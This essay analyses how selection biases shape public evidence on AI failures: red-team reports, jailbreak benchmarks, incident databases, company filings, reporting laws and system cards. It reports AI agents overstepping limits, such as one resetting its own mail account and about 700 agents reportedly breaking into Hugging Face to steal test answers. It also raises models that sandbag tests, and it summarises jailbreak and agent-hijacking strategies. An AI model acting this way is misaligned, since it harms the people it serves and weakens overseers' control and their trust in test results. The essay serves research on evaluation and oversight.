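Outsiders can measure the effect of selection only for the competition, because only it has a full count of successful attacks. About 1,670 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of 19,600 attempts) and about 60 against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of 12,000). The test set contains 44 of the attacks on Opus and, with a limit of nine for each of 41 scenarios, at most 369 of those on Gemini. It therefore includes roughly three-quarters of the successful attacks on Opus but at most 22% of those on Gemini. The ratio of Gemini attacks to Opus attacks fell from about 28 to 1 in the full count to at most about 8 to 1 in the test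 set. The limit makes sense for a test set, which would otherwise consist largely of attacks on the weakest models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that had a limit of five and also used a stricter automated judge to screen the attacks first.

The 95 public attacks are a much less representative sample. All of them worked on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, and none worked on a closed commercial model. The organisers presumably wanted to limit misuse, but a reader who saw only these attacks could conclude that commercial agents are immune.

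### Novelty

Shapira and colleagues set aside weaknesses that earlier papers had documented, such as hallucination on its own. The DEF CON judges also turned down single examples of known failure modes. This saves readers' time, but when a report doesn't mention a weakness, readers can't tell whether it was absent or left out because it was already known.

Suppose a red team reports in 2025 that a fake system message hijacks an agent in 30% of attempts. The team's 2026 report might leave this fault out because the developer has fixed it, or because it remains unfixed but is already well known. Someone who counts the faults in each year's report would record an improvement in either case.

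Old faults persist. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in participants' attacks, so they counted familiar strategies along with new ones. Two of the three most successful strategies were telling the agent to switch off its safety checks and offering it rewards or threatening it with punishment. These worked in 4.1% and 4.0% of the attempts that used them, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Researchers had discussed both strategies long before the study, so a paper limited to new attacks would have left them out.

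Novelty also affects which attacks researchers choose to study. Many academic papers use gradient methods, which compute a string of text that defeats a model's safeguards but require access to the model's internal workings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work just as well, and they note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums. The research literature may therefore overrepresent attacks that few real attackers would bother with.

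### Fixability

Only one of Microsoft's five cases reports a fix. The red team found that a video service relied on an outdated component, which let a malicious file reach internal systems. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Another case, about chatbots and users in distress, describes the testers' conversations but gives no result or remedy. Microsoft was still writing its guidelines for such tests.

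So Microsoft did not require a fix before it would publish a case, and fixability seems to be a weaker filter here than in bug bounties. Fixability still affects how much readers learn. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers who get a harmful answer from a model may not know how likely it is to recur, why the model produced it or whether other people would call it harmful. Testers can usually answer all three questions about a conventional security flaw, which makes it much easier to write up. Some of the other cases may also have had unpublished fixes, since the red team only finds risks and leaves the repairs to product teams.

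An attack can also be too dangerous to publish in full because it has no remedy. Dziemian and colleagues describe the attack templates that worked most widely only in general terms, to prevent misuse.

### Illustrative value

In the memorable first case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent they did not own to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved what the agent called the "nuclear" option, the agent reset its email account and lost access to its own mail.

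The same agents also had duller problems. One kept replying to emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software update partway through the study. Shapira and colleagues mention these faults while describing how they set up the agents, and give no counts. An office that adopted such agents would probably run into repeated emails long before it lost a mailbox. But the lost mailbox makes a better case study because it shows how an agent can do serious damage while trying to be discreet.

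A report can also print a vivid example in place of a number that the testers already have. To look for gender bias, Microsoft's testers sent each of several prompts to an image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. The published case shows four images of a secretary and a boss, but gives no tally. The four images show what the problem looks like, but readers can't tell from them whether the generator drew a male boss 30 times out of 50 or every time.

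### The preference for success

The filters discussed so far mostly hide system failures, but academic publishing can make systems look easier to break than they are. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that new, successful attacks with large effects are attractive to publish, while failed attacks, failed replications and details of how much tuning an attack needed may never appear. They expect that developers' own reports tend to make systems look harder to break than they are.

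Most attacks have settings, and researchers can try many and report the best. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches a model a code and then sends it harmful requests in that code. Against the model Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, but the average was 16. A paper that reported only the best version would give a success rate about five times the average.

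A single headline figure can overstate what a casual attacker could do. It would also understate what a persistent attacker could do, because every one of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one version. Some of the increase over the headline figure comes from having more tries, and some may come from judging errors, but the figure can still be too low for a persistent attacker.

Comparisons between attacks are even easier to distort. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the new method could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one had only one.

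To test repetition alone, researchers sent each unmodified harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition accounts for much of the apparent power of some elaborate attacks.

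Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that changing the number of tries or searches each attack gets can reverse which one looks stronger. On one model, an attack that rewords requests beat one that wraps them in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. When the researchers gave the story attack five tries instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five searches to one, the story attack won by 50 points.

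The choice of judge mattered even more for attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. These succeeded 96% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to one that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

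The effort of tuning an attack is harder to see. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested searches for an effective string over 250 rounds of 512 candidates each, or up to 128,000 candidates in total, but the success rate counts only the final response. Readers therefore learn little from that rate about how much effort a real attacker would need.

The published figures may still be accurate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 published attacks under matching conditions. The average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the original average, although individual results differed by 5.7 points on average. The researchers reworked a reproduction only if it fell more than ten points short of the original, which probably made the agreement look slightly better than it was. The larger problem is which attacks and settings researchers choose to report.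 Failed attacks are sometimes published, though, and *Agents of Chaos* describes several.

### Where testers look

Selection starts before anyone has found a failure, because testers choose where to look. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue that testers with open-ended instructions drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, especially when they are rewarded for finding easily identified harms. The researchers sorted nearly 15,000 conversations by topic. Some came from red teams, including one at Anthropic and one at an earlier DEF CON event, and others came from ordinary users who had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable.

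| Topic | Conversations flagged by users | Anthropic red team | DEF CON red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 3% | 0.2% | 12% |

The users' column is also a skewed sample of failures, because people flag answers they dislike, and someone who wanted help with a crime is unlikely to complain about getting it. The conversations also came from different models, and some users could do things that the testers could not, such as upload documents. But advice was more than fifty times as common among users' complaints as in either red team's conversations, and these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

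Weidinger and colleagues tried to spread testers more evenly across topics by assigning each of them a rule to make the model break and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. Testers largely followed the instructions. A quarter of their conversations were grouped under gender and racial bias, and only 1.3% concerned advice. Assigning topics lets the organisers control where the blind spots are, but they still have to think of a topic before anyone will test it.

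Later exercises have had similar incentives. In one that Kennedy and colleagues describe, 457 people tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible in three set scenarios, such as getting a film assistant to reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked testers for their next event from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find skilled people, but it favours those who can produce many clear violations over those who might spend a week on one subtle problem.

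The agent competition shows that organisers can remove some of the bias. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models had between 130 and 160 testers. But participants could still choose their scenarios and strategies, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Unequal access to models is another source of bias. Ulurmak and Kurban note that researchers can examine and attack the internals of open models in ways that closed models don't allow, so a longer list of known failures may only mean that a model was easier to test.

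### Lessons and samples

Selecting for instructiveness is still a good way to write for defenders. The largest family of similar attacks in the competition had 63 members, all from one participant, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. Together, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An engineer needs to see only one or two of them, and a report that drew its examples at random would waste space on repeats. Shapira and colleagues wanted only to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, and an example doesn't have to be typical to do that.

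Readers go wrong when they treat the chosen cases as a representative sample. Two of the five Microsoft cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe involve users with no hostile intent, but readers can't infer from this what share of failures are accidental. Bullwinkel and colleagues also complain that most safety research overlooks accidental failures. The competition's results are even easier to misread. When the organisers reran their 2,679 selected attacks on every model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% of attempts during the competition. The increase is unsurprising, because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model. But a customer who took 45% as the chance that an attempted attack would succeed would overestimate it by a factor of about five. Even 8.5% is probably too high for ordinary use, since participants could read the agent's whole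 conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

Reviews of red teaming can add another layer of selection. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six exercises that its authors found by searching for reports and news stories. They acknowledge that the six don't reflect the full range of red teaming and that companies don't disclose all their methods. The search would very likely have missed an exercise that produced nothing worth announcing.

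## Legibility: harms that leave no single clear event

A red team can point to the conversation in which a system failed, but many harms from AI systems in ordinary use have no single moment of failure. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months. A model that scores loan applications may turn down slightly too many people from one district every week for years. Neither failure can be traced to a particular day, yet incident databases and reporting laws mainly cover events that have a date.

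### Six steps into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, whose pass rates multiply. One of their examples of a harm likely to get through is an American chatbot's shocking answer, which spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. Their example of a harm unlikely to get through is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. The table shows how both cases fare at each filter, with some details added for illustration.

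| Step | What has to happen | Shocking chatbot answer | Credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could notice it | The user sees it at once | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | It plainly came from a chatbot | Applicants may not know that a model scored them |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The user takes a screenshot | The lender has files, but nobody compares them by postcode |
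| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The post goes viral and the company responds | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Dozens of articles appear in English | There is no article to pick up |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | It describes one event | It would describe a pattern |

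In the paper's example, the lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever formally names the pattern.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and unmistakably due to AI, such as a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, especially if the victims are English speakers with the resources to make themselves heard. They expect databases to miss harms that are slow, subtle and thinly spread, particularly among marginalised or remote groups and in fields without a regulator. Other cases fall in between because someone has recorded them but they later meet resistance, such as algorithmic bias that comes out only through litigation, or terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet.

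These profiles are informed judgements, because the paper doesn't measure how likely any class is to be included. Its account of how the databases work does make them believable. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit incidents they have read about in an article. A few actively search for incidents, some with translation software, but a harm that no journalist has covered has almost no chance of being recorded.

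Under the OECD monitor's definition, an incident can be a "series of events", so a slow harm could qualify. In practice, the monitor's software groups news articles within a rolling four-day window and may treat articles further apart as separate incidents. A death followed by a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement could become four entries.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles. They separately estimated that there were millions of such conversations. The monitor therefore overstated the number of cases it contained and included almost none of the conversations that hadn't ended in physical harm.

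The same search of the AI Incident Database produced twelve matches for 2025. Six concerned individuals, three were reports of safety tests, and three were general accounts, including a warning from the American Psychological Association. The researchers estimated that they represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the general accounts. Widespread harms can get into a database, but often as an article about a trend, and an analyst who counts entries will give that article the same weight as a report of a single death.

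### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, from October 2026, shows which AI incidents involving children reach public trackers. The researchers collected 1,331 incidents in which an AI system had harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from a public repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They labelled each incident by the harm to the child, the harm to wider society and the main failure behind it.

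Sexualisation, which includes fake nude images, was the main harm to the child in 316 incidents, and sexual exploitation in another 131. Together they made up a third of the collection. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents, self-harm for 69 and deteriorating health for 66. The researchers also had a label for desensitisation but did not apply it to any incident.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns readers not to conclude that sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependence or subtle persuasion, because dependence and persuasion build up in private. This is an expectation the study could not test, since all its incidents came from the databases and it had no outside count to compare them with.

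Recorded cases of sexualisation outnumber those of compulsive use by four to one, so the true order would be the reverse if a case of sexualisation were more than four times as likely to enter a database. A difference that large seems plausible. A fake nude image that circulates around a school leaves a file, identifiable victims and perhaps a police report, whereas the only evidence that a child can't stop talking to a chatbot may be their parents' worry.

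The number of children exposed also suggests that the collection misses most cases of serious dependence. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers, or roughly ten million people, said they regularly used AI companions. If only one in a thousand became seriously dependent, there would be about 10,000 cases in the United States alone, compared with 79 incidents of compulsive use in the whole collection. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the true rate would have to be tiny for the collection to contain most of the cases.

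The study's rules probably also excluded some slow harms. It defined an incident as a discrete event or episode that became public through credible reporting, and required enough detail to identify both a harm and a failure. An article about teenagers' growing attachment to chatbots might meet neither condition.

Incident databases sometimes record dependence on a chatbot because of how it ended. In one case the paper describes, a fourteen-year-old formed a relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers labelled the harm as loss of life, and the failure as overreliance or misleadingly human design. They point out that this could have happened without any single message crossing a safety threshold. If the teenager had withdrawn from friends for two years and then recovered, the databases would probably have no record of the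 case.

Readers of the databases therefore see mainly the worst cases of dependence. This makes the problem look rarer than it is and a typical case look more dangerous than it is. Severity cut-offs have the same two effects, which occur here even though no one has set a cut-off.

The paper's findings about causes are weaker than its counts of harms. Two researchers independently classified the type of failure in a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement score was 0.67. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and none came from a child.

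### What companies tell investors

A harm recorded in a database can still be missing from other public records. *Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026, compares incidents with companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The filings must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a company may be liable for misleading statements in them.

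The researchers started with 9,001 incidents from three databases. In 1,901 of these, a company that provided or deployed the system had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and a person who labelled samples of 100 agreed with them closely. In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, about half, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

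Two incidents from November 2024 show how a company can disclose the risk of a single clear event but leave out a less visible harm. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of that type of risk in one filing before the incident and one after it. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but neither filing included that type of risk.

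| Incidents | Share whose risk type the company never mentioned |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as false outputs, unreliable behaviour and security faults | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as damage to public information or concentration of power | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society as a whole | 78% |

Chance can't explain the gap between the first two rows. A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

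The gap has been measured, but its cause is less certain. *Whose Risks Count?* attributes it mainly to companies' financial risk. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using the product, all of which can lose the company money. Hardly anyone can sue over damage to public information. Poor legibility would produce a similar pattern, because a harm with no identifiable victim is also harder to recognise.

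Some of the details favour the financial explanation. Fraud has obvious victims, but companies never mentioned the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents. Many of these involved scam advertisements with deepfakes, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. For harms that demean or stereotype groups of people, the share never mentioned fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% afterwards. Companies probably began to list more AI risks after the release of ChatGPT, since such harms can't have become that much easier to recognise in so short a time. For social system harms, the share fell only from 99% to 96%.

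This comparison overstates how well the filings cover the incidents, because a general warning counted as a mention even if it contained nothing about the incident. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. All 1,901 incidents were clear enough to enter a database, so the study provides little evidence about harms that nobody reported, such as those a credit-scoring model might cause.

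Chatbot dependence belongs to a risk type called overreliance and unsafe use. In more than half of the incidents of this type, companies never mentioned the risk. Tesla warns investors about drivers who trust its driver-assistance features too much, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely leave out the equivalent risks of their chatbots.

### Legal thresholds

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps because they require reports whether or not journalists or investors are interested. The main laws differ in whom they cover and which harms trigger a report.

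| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities for high-risk systems; the EU AI Office for general-purpose models | The Act doesn't require publication |
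| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's parameters or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary from 2027, but not the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Harm on a catastrophic scale, security breaches and loss of control | The state | The law doesn't require publication |

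Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European definition is the broadest, though Mengesha and colleagues argue that it still excludes many harms most people would consider serious. If the credit-scoring model operated in the EU, it would probably count as a high-risk system, and unlawful discrimination would probably count as a serious incident. But the Act requires a report only once the provider has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The duty therefore works best for harms that would have come to light anyway, since a provider that never compares refusals by postcode will have nothing to report.

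SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident", as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises it. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the deaths would exceed 50 but would not be a single incident. Loss of control probably wouldn't apply either, because the chatbot might have been working as its developer intended.

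Even the reporting form is designed around a single event. According to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description, and must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but a parent worried about a child's attachment to a chatbot would struggle to give a date or explain why the case qualifies, even though they could describe the problem.

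Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor may see them, but CalMatters (2025) notes that their copies may omit whatever companies describe as trade secrets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the state may also share reports with the federal government. Officials could therefore know about a serious incident long before the public sees it counted in a yearly total.

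The first prominent test of SB 53 involved an easily recognised harm, the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

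LawAI, which analyses AI law, explains that three of the four triggers did not apply because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI considers it possible but far from clear that the attack met these conditions.

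LawAI calls this an exceptionally high bar for a basic, inexpensive duty, since governments would presumably want to hear about such events before they cause mass harm. That is a good objection. A narrow trigger tells companies clearly when they have to report and spares a small office thousands of trivial reports, but the attack on Hugging Face was not trivial. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

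Lowering the severity threshold would make attacks like this one reportable, but it would do little to get slow harms reported. A law could cover slow harms by requiring companies to report rates at regular intervals, such as the share of users who show signs of dependence, instead of waiting for an event. None of the incident duties in the table requires such regular reports.

### Wei Dai's argument about deployment

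The evidence so far concerns what gets recorded. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, addresses a later stage, when leaders decide whether to release a system. The post contains no measurements. Its argument rests on assumptions about how leaders behave and mainly concerns existential risk from much more capable AI.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy without a solution. Solving legible problems therefore removes obstacles to deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm.

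In a hypothetical case, the legible problems take six years to solve and the illegible ones take ten, with separate teams working on each. Leaders deploy after six years, with four years of work on the illegible problems remaining. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in four years, leaders deploy then, with six years of work remaining. But if someone explains the illegible problems to the leaders at the start, the leaders wait the full ten years. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it, and more urgent than working directly on either kind of problem.

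Dai also expects problems that leaders can't understand to be neglected, because researchers and funders will find them hard to understand too. Problems missing from the public record would be neglected for the same reason, since Dai's definition depends on the information that leaders have. A leader who relied on incident databases would know much more about fake nude images than about dependence. This connection is plausible, but none of the studies above examined what leaders read or how it affected their decisions.

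Several readers replied that legibility is a matter of degree, and Dai agrees that the two categories are a simplification. This still affects the conclusion, because trying to solve a partly legible problem may be a good way to make it clearer to others, as one commenter suggests. A problem can also be legible to one group and not to another. For example, many safety researchers regard the risk of losing control of AI as obvious, while much of the public does not. In that case it is hard to say which work would bring deployment forward.

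A more damaging reply is that leaders may deploy a system even when they understand its problems. One commenter points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects that competition would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. The Grok case is only one example and concerns a customer's decision rather than a developer's, but it shows that a failure everyone could understand did not deter a major buyer.

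Dai answers that the argument can be restated to cover only problems that would hold back deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but it may then apply to few cases. If competition overrides every known problem, no safety work brings deployment forward, and solving a legible problem is simply useful. The size of the effect depends on how often leaders delay deployment because of a known problem, which nobody in the exchange measured.

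Readers also asked for examples. Dai mentions two legible problems: models that help terrorists build biological weapons and models that express a wish to exterminate humanity. Dai initially preferred not to give examples of illegible problems, expecting that most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them as unreal, but pointed to earlier lists of philosophical problems. Dai later published a list of problems that Dai had tried to make more legible, some of which have become clearer to others over time. The initial reluctance is understandable, but it makes the argument hard to test. A critic in the comments suggests that legible problems may mostly be the important ones, in which case the advice would divert scarce researchers to fruitless work.

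Dai's post mentions a further objection, based on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to work on legible problems first. Learning to align today's models, for instance by training them on people's ratings of their answers, may build the skills needed for harder and less obvious problems. Another commenter worries that this kind of training makes the illegible problems worse.

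Emotional dependence on chatbots doesn't fit neatly into either of Dai's categories. It was easy to overlook while it only made people lonelier, but it became much more legible after several deaths, lawsuits and news stories. One commenter on the post suggests that many safety researchers may expect other problems to become more legible too as AI becomes more capable, though the commenter's own views are closer to Dai's. If those researchers are right, they can prepare solutions in advance and spend less effort on persuasion. But leaders would then often learn about a slow harm only after it had caused an event serious enough to report.

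## What system cards report and leave out

Developers can test a model before release to learn how it fails, without waiting for an incident. They publish some of the results in system cards, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages. Unlike the editors of an incident database, a developer knows how many tests it ran, so it can publish failure rates as well as examples. But it also sells the model and decides which tests to run, which version to test and which results to describe.

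### How developers put a card together

A score in a system card can describe any of several versions of a model. Developers save copies, called snapshots, at various points in training. They may also make a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic released the finished September model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's November release.

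The scores in the September card come from final snapshots by default. But refusals would have lowered the model's scores on many of the tests about known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it considers representative. According to a summary two pages earlier, all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Someone who read only that summary would attribute the helpful-only snapshot's scores to the final one.

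System cards can also name the wrong model. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. In April it had removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview because the words came from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists these corrections at the front of each card. Without access to the transcripts, readers would have had little chance of spotting the misattributed quotation.

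Developers also decide how much to test each model. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because it doesn't expect the results to change its risk assessment. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it means skipping the studies most likely to reveal an unexpected ability.

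A result may also appear in a different document. Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that OpenAI used to decide its risk ratings from "additional informational assessments".

System cards give some subjects far more space than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about twelve pages on whether the model can evade monitors and less than one on simulated conversations about mental health. Anthropic's September card has about four pages on mental health, with headings for self-harm and disordered eating but not for emotional dependence. Page counts are a crude measure, and the mental health tests may touch on dependence. But harms that build up over months are hard to test for before release.

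### Missing and empty cards

Some models are released without a system card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published it a week later, but did so afterwards. According to Fortune, OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 and told reporters this was because the model was "not a frontier model".

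Many other cards contain nothing about risk. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024.

| Models on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|
| All models | 765,973 |
| With a card | 461,181 |
| With a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 |
| With substantive information in that section | 9,668 |
| With risk information not copied from another card | 2,672 |

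About 2% of the cards had substantive information about risk. In 52,983 cards, the risk section still contained the template's request to fill it in. The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in October 2022 to 14%. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards, of which 2,863 were distinct.

Cards for popular models appear fuller. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models with publicly available parameters. All but two had a card, and 376 (75%) had fields specifically about safety. These fields often contained only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test method or observed failures. A keyword search also found terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in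 the documentation of 256 models. The presence of these terms doesn't show that anyone tested for the dangers, and the 75% figure probably overstates how much readers can learn about safety from the cards.

### Results that readers can't interpret

Large companies usually publish test results but often leave out how they got them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 index uses rewritten indicators and adds companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

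According to Wan and colleagues, companies gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their safety tests, and none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can bias a risk estimate in either direction. A model trained on the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned to refuse the specific requests in a safety test will look safer.

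In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard that lists what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so most others would probably have done worse. Usually two of the researchers assessed each test independently before the group settled any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

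| Report | Criteria met at least partly, for the best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they can't have ignored it, but the omissions still limited what readers could conclude.

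OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory problems in virology, using a version of the test with one correct answer per question. The model scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1. The test's creators later ran both models on a harder version that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real increase in ability. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three.

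Anthropic's September card does better on some of these points. It gives average scores for human experts and sets numerical thresholds for "notable" ability in several tests. The virology test was updated after the previous card, and the September card reports scores on both versions. Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the new version (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the old one (0.56 to 0.59). Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and readers can use both sets of scores to judge that for themselves.

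It seems harder to state in advance what would change the conclusion. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's November models. Graders estimated that biology teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the second of its two biology thresholds, but objects that readers need to know what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Without that information, they can't tell whether the rise from 8.4 to 15 days covers most of the distance to the threshold or only a small part.

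Readers also have to trust that test scores reflect the model's full ability. A model that recognises a test might deliberately score low, which would make a dangerous ability look absent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks.

### Subjects that developers leave to others

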